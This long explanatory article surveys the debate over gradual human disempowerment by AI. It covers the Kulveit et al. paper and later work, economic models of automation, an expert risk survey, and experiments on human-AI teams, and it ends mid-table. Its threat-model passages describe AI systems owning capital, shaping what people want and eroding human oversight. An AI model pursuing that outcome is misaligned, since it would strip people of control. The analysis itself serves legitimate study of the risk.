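In this example pay almost doubles while people lose the first six tasks. Even when they have lost nine, they earn slightly more than they did at the start. An observer before the peak would be in much the same position as someone studying bank tellers in 2004. Pay would also rise if some tasks always remained human and the collapse never came, so we can't tell from pay alone which path we are on.

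The 30 per cent figure is arbitrary, and a different one would move the peak. The table also leaves out whatever people might earn by owning the machines.

### From firms to governments and culture

Kulveit and colleagues think politics would fail to help, mainly because governments need people for many of the same reasons firms do. A state that taxes workers benefits when they are educated and productive, and it has to offer them something in return. They argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens had political representation. They point to countries that rely on oil revenue, many of whose governments depend little on their citizens and are poorly accountable to them. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

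Governments also need people to carry out their orders. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and rulers who know this have to be more careful. If machines did the work of soldiers, police and officials, a ruler would no longer need the cooperation of many thousands of people. This check on rulers was never reliable, since the authorities at Peterloo had men willing to attack the crowd, but automation could remove it altogether.

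The argument about culture is looser. Until now, people have written the songs, news and sermons that other people absorb, and beliefs that badly harm the people who hold them tend to run out of followers. AI systems could produce much of this material and also provide companionship and advice. Ideas might then spread because they suit the AI systems or the companies that run them, regardless of how those ideas affect people.

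David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, described an extreme version on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The resources that keep one person alive might support a huge number of virtual beings that seem more sympathetic and morally superior, and the public could come to regard spending those resources on "legacy" humans as irresponsible. In this scenario, persuasion would disempower people, which assumes a large change in what they value.

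The three systems can weaken one another. Voters might ask the state to protect jobs, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If they succeed, they automate further and have more to spend next time. A government with powerful AI could also more easily influence what citizens believe, which would make it harder for them to organise. Kulveit and colleagues think this is why people might fail to stop the process even if they noticed it.

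Losses inside one company are not enough to cause any of this. A newspaper that no longer employed printers still operated in a city full of taxpayers, voters and customers. The argument about tax revenue applies only if automation spreads across most of a country's economy, and the argument about soldiers applies only if it spreads through the armed forces and the police. Humanity would be permanently disempowered only if the same thing happened in nearly every important country, because a country where people kept their influence could resist or offer an alternative.

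### What the paper assumes

The biggest technical assumption is that machines will outcompete people in almost every role, including decision-making and companionship. The paper doesn't try to establish when this will happen, and its argument doesn't depend on sudden AI progress. But the argument would be weaker if people were still needed for some bottleneck tasks for a long time, because firms and governments would still have to take account of the people who did them.

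The paper also makes a bolder assumption about history, that institutions have served people reliably "only because of the necessity of human participation". The history of the hand-loom weavers is consistent with this, but rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no employer needs. Pensioners vote, and many have children who work and pay taxes, so their case doesn't tell us what a state would do if it needed none of its citizens. No society has been in that position, so the claim is hard to support or refute.

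The paper describes ways in which ownership, votes and law could fail, but it doesn't show that they would. It also covers how the economy, the state and culture could damage one another more fully than how they could repair one another. A state that is still responsive could tax automated firms and distribute the money, which would give citizens more economic power and therefore more political power. The same links between institutions would then work in people's favour. The paper has no measurements that would show which effect is stronger.

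For these reasons, the six claims are best read as an account of how humanity could lose control, with some steps better supported than others. The paper gives no overall probability. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. It was a position paper, a format for arguing a point of view, and its abstract calls for research and new forms of governance.

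### How the authors put the case in 2026

Kulveit has since concentrated on economists who expect human work or property to keep its value. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), he argues that their models rest on assumptions that may fail once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. For example, the models usually assume that production serves human wants and that those wants are fairly stable. But AI systems might own capital and spend money on their own goals, and they might be able to change what people want, much as parents can shape the wishes of a five-year-old.

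Most models also take property rights for granted. Kulveit answers the old idea of human stockholders of last resort by pointing out that owning something often means that a state or a company records the ownership in a database and that a government is willing and able to enforce it. Shares protect their owners only as long as somebody with power respects the shares, so a person who has lost all political influence can't count on them. The members of London's futures exchange received their share of the sale price after the trading floor became worthless, but British courts could enforce their claims.

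He also attacks the reassuring argument from comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary should still hire one, because each hour of typing takes an hour away from surgery. The operator of an AI system doesn't face that choice if they can start another copy. If a copy types as well as a person and costs 10 cents an hour to run, an employer has no reason to pay a human typist more than about 10 cents an hour. Kulveit adds that the effective wage could fall to zero, since dealing with a slow human worker has its own costs. His argument is strongest where computers and energy are plentiful. If they are scarce, running another copy means giving up another valuable use of the computer, and human work keeps more of its value.

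To show how fragile such models are, Kulveit supposes that a conclusion rests on ten assumptions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right. All ten would be right only about 0.6 per cent of the time. This warning is fair, but it applies equally to the six-link chain from reassigned tasks to lost control. In both cases, multiplying the probabilities exaggerates the doubt if the assumptions or links tend to hold or fail together.

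David Krueger, another co-author of the paper, is more definite about the danger. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026), he expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in about five years unless governments change course. He thinks complete disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not, and he calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. His estimate covers a sudden takeover by rogue AI as well as the gradual route, so it isn't a probability for gradual disempowerment alone.

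By autumn 2026, the idea of gradual disempowerment had reached a general audience. In October, the CBS News report *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem". That month, the authors' website still carried the January 2025 statement that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

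## The dispute over the argument, 2025 and 2026

Critics have raised three objections to the argument for gradual disempowerment. Some economists expect firms to go on needing people for part of the work, which would preserve people's bargaining power and stop the process early. If they are wrong, the outcome depends much more on owners and on politics. Other critics accept that firms might do without workers, but think owners would keep control with the help of AI advisers they could trust. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the argument leaves out the protests and political conflict that such a change would provoke.

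### Why the last task is the hardest to replace

In *O-Ring Automation*, the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb start from Kremer's model of production, in which one bad step ruins the product. They add a worker with limited time. When a machine takes over one step, the worker can use the freed time to do the remaining steps better.

Suppose a worker has 12 hours for three steps. Each step's quality equals the hours the worker spends on it, and the product's value is the three qualities multiplied together. A machine does any step with quality 4, the same quality the worker achieves by dividing the time equally.

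| Steps done by the machine | Worker's hours on each remaining step | Value of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 × 6 × 6 = 144 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 × 4 × 12 = 192 |
| 3 | – | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 |

The first two replacements triple the value of the product, and the third cancels the gain. To match the worker on the last step, the machine would need a quality of 12, three times the worker's quality at the start. The first step is much easier to take over, and even a machine of quality 2 would be worth using there, because 2 × 6 × 6 is 72. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that forecasts that only add up the tasks a machine can do will overstate how many people lose their jobs.

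The example slightly overstates the case for keeping the worker. Quality doesn't keep rising with time, and a clerk with 12 hours to check one invoice will finish early. The firm also has to pay the worker, so it would still automate the last step if the wage exceeded 128, the value the worker adds there.

Charles Jones, another economist, applies a similar idea to the whole economy, arguing that its weakest links limit output. Suppose machines supply nine tenths of all tasks in unlimited quantities at almost no cost. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of one half), output can rise only tenfold, because the remaining tenth of tasks limits it. Nearly all the income goes to whoever does those tasks. The scarce tasks' share of income grows here, whereas every task's share was fixed in the earlier table where pay collapsed. Pay therefore holds up as long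 as one human task remains, at least for people who can do it.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled what happens if machines take over the last tenth too. Their *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that the simplest are automated first. If there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do, wages may rise for ever. If human ability has a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier, if automation displaces workers faster than the economy builds up the capital to employ them productively.

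Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) describes work after machines can do everything of economic value. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. As computing power grows, machines take over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, and their wages settle at the value of the computing power that could reproduce what they do. That could be a decent wage if computing power has other valuable uses. But if reproducing everybody's work would take one unit of computing power and the economy has 999 units, people earn a thousandth of all income, even if everyone has a job and nobody's pay has fallen. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

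These models differ less than their conclusions suggest, mainly over whether machines will remain unable to do some necessary task. That is a question about technology, and economic theory can't settle it. Where the steps of a job depend heavily on one another, the bottleneck models are probably the better guide to the next few years. But they give no reason to think that any particular bottleneck is permanent, and firms have more reason to automate a bottleneck task when the people doing it are well paid, as happened with hand-loom weaving.

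### When a whole task changes hands at once

Many tasks don't depend on one another in this way. When a firm translates unrelated letters, having a person translate one doesn't improve the translation of another. The cost model by Banerjee and colleagues fits this simpler case. It gives each task to whichever party is cheaper once risk is counted, a rule they call the Human-AI Substitution Principle.

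Suppose a person costs 50 for a piece of work, plus 5 for the risk of mistakes, absence or resignation. An AI system costs 20 to run, plus 30 for the risk that it will fail, break a rule or damage the firm's reputation. Developing the system cost 1,000, which the firm spreads over all its deployments. With 100 deployments, the AI costs 60 against the person's 55, so the person keeps all the work. With 500, the AI costs 52 and the firm gives it all the work. The firm switches completely because costs are linear, so each piece of work handed to the AI saves the same amount.

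The model also implies that a firm that has once found it best to use only AI will never have reason to go back, provided that the AI's risk-adjusted cost never rises, the person's cost stays the same and switching costs almost nothing. Those are strong conditions. A worker might accept lower pay, and in an extension of the model the worker can respond by retraining or redesigning the task. The model also takes the number of deployments as given, although in practice a firm chooses how widely to use a system it has paid for.

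Besides a required minimum human share, a high risk cost can keep people involved while it stays high. If a wrong answer could bring a lawsuit, the 30 in the example might be 300. People also keep tasks they still do more cheaply than an AI, perhaps negotiating a contract that an AI drafted, but they could lose those too if the AI's cost fell further. Banerjee and colleagues don't model wages across the economy or the creation of new tasks, so their result is about who gets a given task and can't show how many people will have work.

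If AI lets a firm remove a layer of management without raising its costs, the cheapest structure may have fewer layers, with each remaining manager supervising more people or systems. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded superior approves more proposals without studying them. A firm that cuts managers to save on salaries could therefore hand over real authority as a side effect.

Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* summarises working papers by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One estimates that automating tasks with computer vision makes financial sense for less than 4 per cent of what American employers pay for labour. Full automation often costs too much for the amount of work it would replace, so partial automation is much more common. The estimate depends on how many users share the cost of a system, as in the example above. A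 vendor that sells one system to thousands of firms can make automation profitable where no single firm could.

For another of the MIT papers, workers gave more than 17,000 ratings of AI output on over 3,000 text tasks from their own occupations. The output was at least minimally acceptable without edits 47 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the type of job. The researchers found steady improvement across many tasks and little sign of sudden jumps. If the trend continues, they expect success rates of 80 to 95 per cent on most text tasks by 2029. They think this steadiness gives workers and governments time to adapt. That may be too hopeful, because in a model like Banerjee's, steady improvement in AI has no effect on who does a task until AI costs less than a person, and then the whole task moves to AI.

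### Keeping people so that other people work

A firm may also keep people for reasons unrelated to what the AI can do. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) models a team whose members work in sequence. Each can see whether the previous one made an effort, while the manager sees only whether the project succeeds and pays bonuses if it does. Workers who see a colleague shirk will shirk too. Since one lapse can spread down the line and make the project fail, modest bonuses are enough to keep everyone working. An AI works even after a colleague has shirked, so it stops the lapse from spreading and weakens the threat that keeps people working.

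An invented example shows how this can protect a worker. Three workers share a project, and effort costs each of them the equivalent of 84. The project is certain to succeed if all three work. Its chance of success is 60 per cent if two work, 40 per cent if one does and 30 per cent if none do. If the first worker shirks, the other two follow and the chance of success falls by 70 points. A success bonus of 120 is enough to prevent this, because 70 per cent of 120 is 84. The second worker needs a bonus of 140, and the third, whose shirking nobody would copy, needs 210. An AI can replace any of them at a cost of 84.

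| Replaced by AI | Bonuses to people | Cost of AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 120 + 140 + 210 | 0 | 470 |
| First worker | 140 + 210 | 84 | 434 |
| Middle worker | 210 + 210 | 84 | 504 |
| Last worker | 140 + 210 | 84 | 434 |
| All three | 0 | 252 | 252 |

Replacing the middle worker costs more than it saves, because the first worker's shirking would no longer spread, so the manager would have to pay that worker a larger bonus. In the full model, the manager does best by replacing people at random, for example on only some projects or shifts. Cheng and colleagues find that the manager never replaces the middle worker and may leave some AI capacity unused. Pay rises for the first two workers and stays the same for the last.

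Their main results apply to a manager with limited AI capacity. That limit matters because a manager with enough AI to replace the whole team has nobody left to motivate and saves far more than by replacing one person, as the bottom row of the table shows. The middle worker, who is safe from being replaced alone, can still be replaced along with everybody else.

Workers can also keep their jobs but lose bargaining power. Krass describes a paper by David Autor and Neil Thompson on what happens when computers take over part of an occupation's work. Accounting clerks lost routine tasks and kept those that needed judgement. Their wages rose, but their numbers fell. Inventory clerks were left with simpler tasks such as counting and weighing, and their numbers rose while their wages fell. Satellite navigation had a similar effect on taxi driving, since drivers no longer need to know the streets.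 The inventory clerks' jobs became easier for others to fill, even though employment figures make them look like a success for people working with machines.

The economists' objection is therefore fairly strong against any forecast that firms will soon replace nearly everyone. It is weaker against the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who give no fixed date and assume that machines will eventually outcompete people in almost every role.

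### Owners and the advisers they trust

Even if that assumption is right and firms no longer need workers, they still have shareholders. In the discussion of Critch's production web, a story in which automated companies come to trade mainly with one another, Critch was asked where an aligned company's resources would go if not to its shareholders. A company whose AI faithfully serves its owners either pays out its profits or reinvests them for the owners' benefit. If the company used up the oxygen its owners breathe, it would be doing something they would plainly reject, and it is hard to see in what sense its AI would be aligned with them.

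Some readers raised a related objection to the 2025 paper. They argued that people with trustworthy AI systems could ask them whether society was heading for disempowerment and how to avoid it. Any warning would then come while people still had the power to act on it.

Both points weaken the more extreme stories, and Aghion and Tirole's model helps to show why. The harm a superior suffers by approving proposals unread depends on *α*, which measures how well the subordinate's choices serve the superior. If *α* is close to 1, an owner who lets an AI adviser decide everything gives up real authority but loses almost nothing of value. But owners who can no longer study the cases have few ways to tell whether *α* has fallen.

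A warning is also of limited use to someone who can't act on it alone. The members of London's futures exchange could see their business leaving for Frankfurt, but knowing this did not bring the traders back. An honest adviser might tell a company's directors that automation across the economy would leave people with little influence, and also that their own company would fail if it didn't automate, and both could be true. The warning would help governments more, because they can impose rules on competing companies if they still want to.

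Beren Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) is the most direct reply to the hope that people could live off their investments. Millidge compares future human owners to the landed aristocracy at the start of the industrial era. The aristocrats held much of the wealth at first, but power passed to the people who built and ran the new industries. Human owners who were worse than AI systems at managing capital would come to depend on those systems, and might eventually lose control of their capital.

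The comparison is useful but somewhat pessimistic. Many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, and some of their decline came from owning land when factories were the better investment. Someone who owns a small part of every company would own part of the new industries too. Moderate spending would not ruin such a person quickly either. Suppose companies without human owners reinvest everything they earn, while people spend a tenth of their investment income and reinvest the rest at the same rate of return. By the time the companies' capital has grown 1,000-fold, people are about 500 times richer, though their capital has halved relative to the companies'.

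That arithmetic does not help people who begin with no capital, and a small minority own most shares even in rich countries. The objection about owners is therefore a poor answer to the fear that most of humanity will lose its influence, though it is a fairly good answer to the fear that companies will abandon their shareholders. Kulveit has stressed in his replies to economists that even shareholders need a government that enforces their claims. The owners' security would then depend on politics, as would everyone else's income.

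### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the 2025 paper together with a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which lesser harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. According to Jedlička, every feedback loop in both accounts makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He traces this to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts to it.

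Against that view, Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's idea that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He also stresses that people act on what they believe is happening. If enough depositors think a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their influence may organise, strike or vote for drastic measures long before it has done so. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in the course of society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, whether or not that AI ever arrives.

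He has a point about the paper's feedback loops. Kulveit and colleagues do include one effect of expectations, but it speeds up the replacement of people. They think students will stop training for professions that they expect AI to take over. Expectations can also slow replacement. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts feared automation, struck, and soon afterwards won a ban on fully automated terminals.

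Not all of Jedlička's mechanisms favour the people at risk. They include counter-mobilisation, which could mean companies organising against the protesters, and differences between political systems, which could let one country race ahead while another holds back. He lists reactance, the urge to resist when freedom seems under threat, but also psychological attachment, which might lead people to defend AI systems. He argues that events could unfold in more ways than the scenarios allow, but he does not show that most of those ways end well, or how strong resistance would have to be.

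Kulveit and colleagues would answer with their point that economic pressure also reshapes politics and culture, for example through lobbying. Resistance would then weaken just when people most needed it.

A simple invented model illustrates the disagreement. People's influence starts at 100 points, and automation removes some each year. In one version, people who resist always win back a fifth of the lost points each year. In the other, which is closer to the 2025 paper, the fraction they win back falls in proportion to their influence, so with 60 points left they win back only 60 per cent as much.

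| Points removed each year | Final influence if resistance keeps its strength | Final influence if resistance weakens with influence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | about 72 |
| 6 | 70 | 0 |

If resistance keeps its strength, faster automation leaves people with less influence, but they keep some as long as it removes fewer than 20 points a year. If resistance weakens as people lose influence, it can recover at most 5 points a year. People then lose all their influence if automation removes 6 points a year. If it removes 4, they keep some unless their influence has already fallen below about 28 points, in which case they lose the rest. Nobody knows the real values, or whether influence can sensibly be reduced to one number. But adding resistance to the argument doesn't by itself refute it. The dispute is over how quickly resistance weakens and how fast the pressure grows.

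Some of the literature does assume its conclusion, as Jedlička complains. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes governments that attend to visible crises, lose the experts who could think further ahead, and so rely more on AI. Elections continue, but important decisions are made elsewhere. In Sahoo's simulation, people's capacity to govern falls beyond recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a formal way to contest AI decisions. These estimates follow from equations that assume each loss contributes to the next, so the simulation is not evidence that real governments behave this way. Sahoo also proposes stronger remedies, including protecting budgets for long-term work and requiring officials to deliberate on some decisions themselves rather than hand them to AI.

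The speed of change matters more in the second version of the model than it may seem. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, want institutional reform, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

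Slow replacement sometimes only delays the outcome. AT&T took decades to replace its operators, but it did replace them. If resistance weakens as people lose influence, however, cutting the yearly loss from 6 points to 4 changes the outcome as well as the timing. Slow institutions could then protect people, if the people in them use the extra time. But institutions that are slow to adopt AI may also be slow to regulate it, and competition may push firms to adopt it faster than legislatures can respond.

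The objection from resistance is the hardest of the three to assess, because it depends on how people would act politically in conditions no society has faced. But it does show that the 2025 paper needs to explain much more fully why opposition would fail before it can treat the loss of control as the natural result of present trends.

### What a panel of experts thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

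For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations carried on as usual, and once assuming cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about.

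One of the 24 was "loss of human agency and autonomy". The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that diminish human control. This could leave people disempowered, less able to shape their lives or "cognitively enfeebled".

Loss of agency was not among the panel's top five risks by expected severity, which were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. On average, the panel put the probability that loss of agency would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at between 5 and 10 per cent with cost-effective safeguards. It gave the concentration of power, which overlaps with gradual disempowerment, a higher probability of 11 per cent with those safeguards and 18 per cent without new ones. Experts thought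 power would be hard to spread out again because the companies building AI are also best placed to profit from it.

None of these figures is a probability of gradual disempowerment. Experts seem to have interpreted loss of agency in quite different ways when they rated it. One mentioned gradual disempowerment by name and gave a catastrophe a 10 per cent chance, or 5 per cent with safeguards. Another was thinking of people who rely on chatbots for emotional support and a possible rise in suicides. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including democratic norms and civil rights, but had no category for people losing influence over the economy. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) also cautions against combining the figures for different risks into one total, because the categories overlap.

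The panel may have been more worried than most. Its members were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and almost four fifths came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues note that such specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do. But they also acknowledge that sudden harms, such as attacks, may be easier to picture on their scale than gradual social changes, and this could have lowered the score for loss of agency.

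The biggest problem is the five-year horizon, because the process might take decades. One expert chose loss of agency as a top concern because people might neglect it until 2030, by which time the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes could have passed. Even a perfectly accurate estimate of the damage by 2030 would not capture that danger.

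## Do people and AI do better together? Experiments from 2023 to 2026

How long people keep their bargaining power depends largely on how much they still add when an AI system can do most of the job. Experiments can measure what people added to the systems available in a particular year, but they can't show what will happen as the systems improve.

Researchers can test whether AI helps people by comparing people who use it with people who don't. To test whether people still help the AI, they need to compare people using the AI with the AI working alone, and many experiments leave out that comparison.

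### What 106 early experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. Because these date from January 2020 to June 2023, few used models like today's. The paper included only experiments that reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. It drew 370 comparisons from them and expressed these in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

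On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 in 100 people without it. But people with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, so on average they failed the stricter test of complementarity.

Results differed by type of task. When people chose among fixed options, such as whether a review was real or fake, the pair scored 0.27 below the better of the person and the AI working alone. When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the pair scored 0.19 above it. Only 34 comparisons involved creative tasks, too few to rule out a true gain of zero, but the difference between the two types of task was too large to attribute to chance. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that creative work mixes inspiration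 with routine filling-in, so the person and the AI can each do something useful. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say. Only three experiments divided the job into parts in advance.

It mattered even more who was better alone. Pairs gained 0.46 when the person was better and lost 0.54 when the AI was. One research team used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time at both of these:

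| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports them. It assumes that the person's mistakes and the AI's are unrelated, and that people keep any answer on which the two agree. With the hotel reviews, exactly one of the two would then be right in about 48 cases out of 100. Always siding with the AI would give the right answer in 69 per cent of those cases, but the participants chose correctly in only about 60 per cent. With the birds, exactly one would be right in about 36 cases out of 100, and the participants chose correctly in about 86 per cent of them.

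On average, neither showing people the AI's confidence nor showing them an explanation of its answer made a measurable difference, although many designers hope these will improve people's judgement. Results varied very widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job.

### Doctors with GPT-4, and GPT-4 without doctors

Later trials in medicine tested much stronger models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one from 2024, in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that GPT-4 scored 92 per cent by itself. A hospital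 that cared only about this score would have done much better using GPT-4 alone.

A more careful way of working together helped the doctors more. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and a customised GPT system each assessed the case independently. The system then summarised where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. Clinicians scored 85 per cent if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent if they gave their own first, compared with 75 per cent for clinicians using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent. The trial was too small to show that the AI alone was better than the pair, but it gave no sign that adding a clinician improved on the AI's score.

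Both trials used prepared cases, so they didn't test how doctors in a clinic question and examine patients and decide which findings are worth writing down.

How much a doctor adds also depends on whether the AI can do the job physically. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients that Sánchez reviews, software that points out suspicious growths on the screen helped doctors find them in 55 per cent of patients, compared with 40 per cent without it. A doctor still has to guide the instrument. By contrast, an AI system that screens eye photographs for diabetic damage met its regulatory targets in a trial of 900 people with no specialist checking its results.

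### Pooling the answers of doctors and models

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used a formula to combine doctors' and AI models' answers, so the doctors didn't have to decide when to trust the AI. They took 2,133 written cases and 40,762 diagnoses from an online platform for doctors, and gave the same cases to five language models from 2024 or earlier. Each doctor or model ranked possible diagnoses. A first place counted for 1, a second for 1/2, a third for 1/3 and so on, multiplied by a weight for how accurate that source had been on other cases.

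Suppose a doctor and a model are weighted equally. The doctor ranks pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while the model ranks the clot first and heart failure second. The clot scores 1.5, pneumonia 1 and heart failure 0.5, so the group's answer is the clot, even though the doctor ranked pneumonia first.

Mixed groups beat single doctors, single models, groups of doctors and groups of models, so they passed the stricter test. Four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor, but adding doctors still helped because doctors and models made different mistakes. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In about a third of those cases, an individual doctor had listed it. Even adding the weakest model, which did worse than the average doctor, usually made a group of doctors slightly more accurate.

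The doctors in this study still helped the AI, but a group adding one more member usually gained more from one of the two best models than from another doctor. The result therefore supports including one doctor but weakens the case for adding a second.

### A colleague or an AI

Experiments on teamwork have had similar results. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 791 staff of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, run between May and July 2024. Each spent a day developing a proposal for a real problem in their own business unit, and the best proposals went to senior managers. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a pair of one research specialist and one commercial specialist, with or without a program built on GPT-4. Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing how people had produced them.

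| | Average quality, compared with one person without AI | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 6% |
| Two people | +0.24 standard deviations | 10% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 8% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15% |

Adding a second person raised average quality by 0.24 standard deviations without AI, but by only 0.02 with it. The AI complemented the first person's work and substituted for the second's. The estimates have wide margins of error, so a second person may still have added something worthwhile even with AI.

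Pairs with AI reached the top tenth about 15 per cent of the time, roughly twice as often as individuals with AI. But a pair spends two people's time on one proposal. If the two worked separately with AI, the chance that at least one of their proposals would reach the top tenth would also be about 15 per cent, assuming that one person's success didn't affect the other's. This comparison therefore gives a company that wants only its very best ideas no clear reason to keep pairs together.

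The company would then have to recognise the better proposal, and human colleagues may help with that. Everyone in the experiment began with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while individuals and pairs with AI did so about 37 per cent of the time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI tends to approve weak ideas that a human colleague would be more likely to object to.

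The AI weakened some of the other reasons for having a colleague. Without it, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff marketable ones, which is why the company pairs them, but both groups proposed a similar mix when working alone with AI. People who rarely developed new products gained as much as 0.32 standard deviations from the AI but almost nothing from working with a colleague without it. People who worked alone with AI reported a larger rise in enthusiasm than pairs without it, though that might not last beyond a single day with a new tool.

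This experiment had no AI-only group, so we can't tell how much the first person added. That is a serious gap, because in many proposals more than three quarters of the sentences came from the AI.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) tested what happens when an AI agent replaces a human colleague. In October 2024 they gave 2,234 people recruited online 40 minutes to create advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each worked in a shared document with either another participant or an AI agent built on GPT-4o. The agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an advertisement. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, but nearly all those with an AI guessed correctly.

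People with an AI partner produced 50 per cent more advertisements per worker than people working in pairs. A pair still made more in total, about 20 advertisements for every 15 from one person with AI. An employer would need about 67 people with AI to match the output of 100 people working in pairs.

Independent raters preferred the text from people working with AI by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and the images from human pairs by about a seventh of a point. The AI-assisted texts were also more alike. Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where the ads appeared 4.9 million times, and found no clear overall difference in clicks, cost per click or time spent reading the report. In this job, the human partner contributed somewhat better pictures and more variety, but the market results gave an employer little reason to pay for them.

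People with an AI partner made 73 per cent fewer edits to the text than people with a human partner and sent 56 per cent more messages, many of them instructions. Those who left more of the writing to the AI tended to get text that was better but resembled everyone else's. The experiment did not test people or AI working alone, so it measures only how an AI partner compares with a human one.

### One radiologist instead of two

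Breast screening provides the best evidence from real patients. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either that arrangement or screening with AI support.

The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images if the score was between 1 and 9, and two did if it was 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. For most women, a score below 10 replaced the second radiologist's opinion. Radiologists made an average of 1.15 readings per woman with AI support, compared with 2.07 without it.

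The figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and from the trial's final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026).

| | Two radiologists | AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
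| Cancers that came to light after screening had missed them, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

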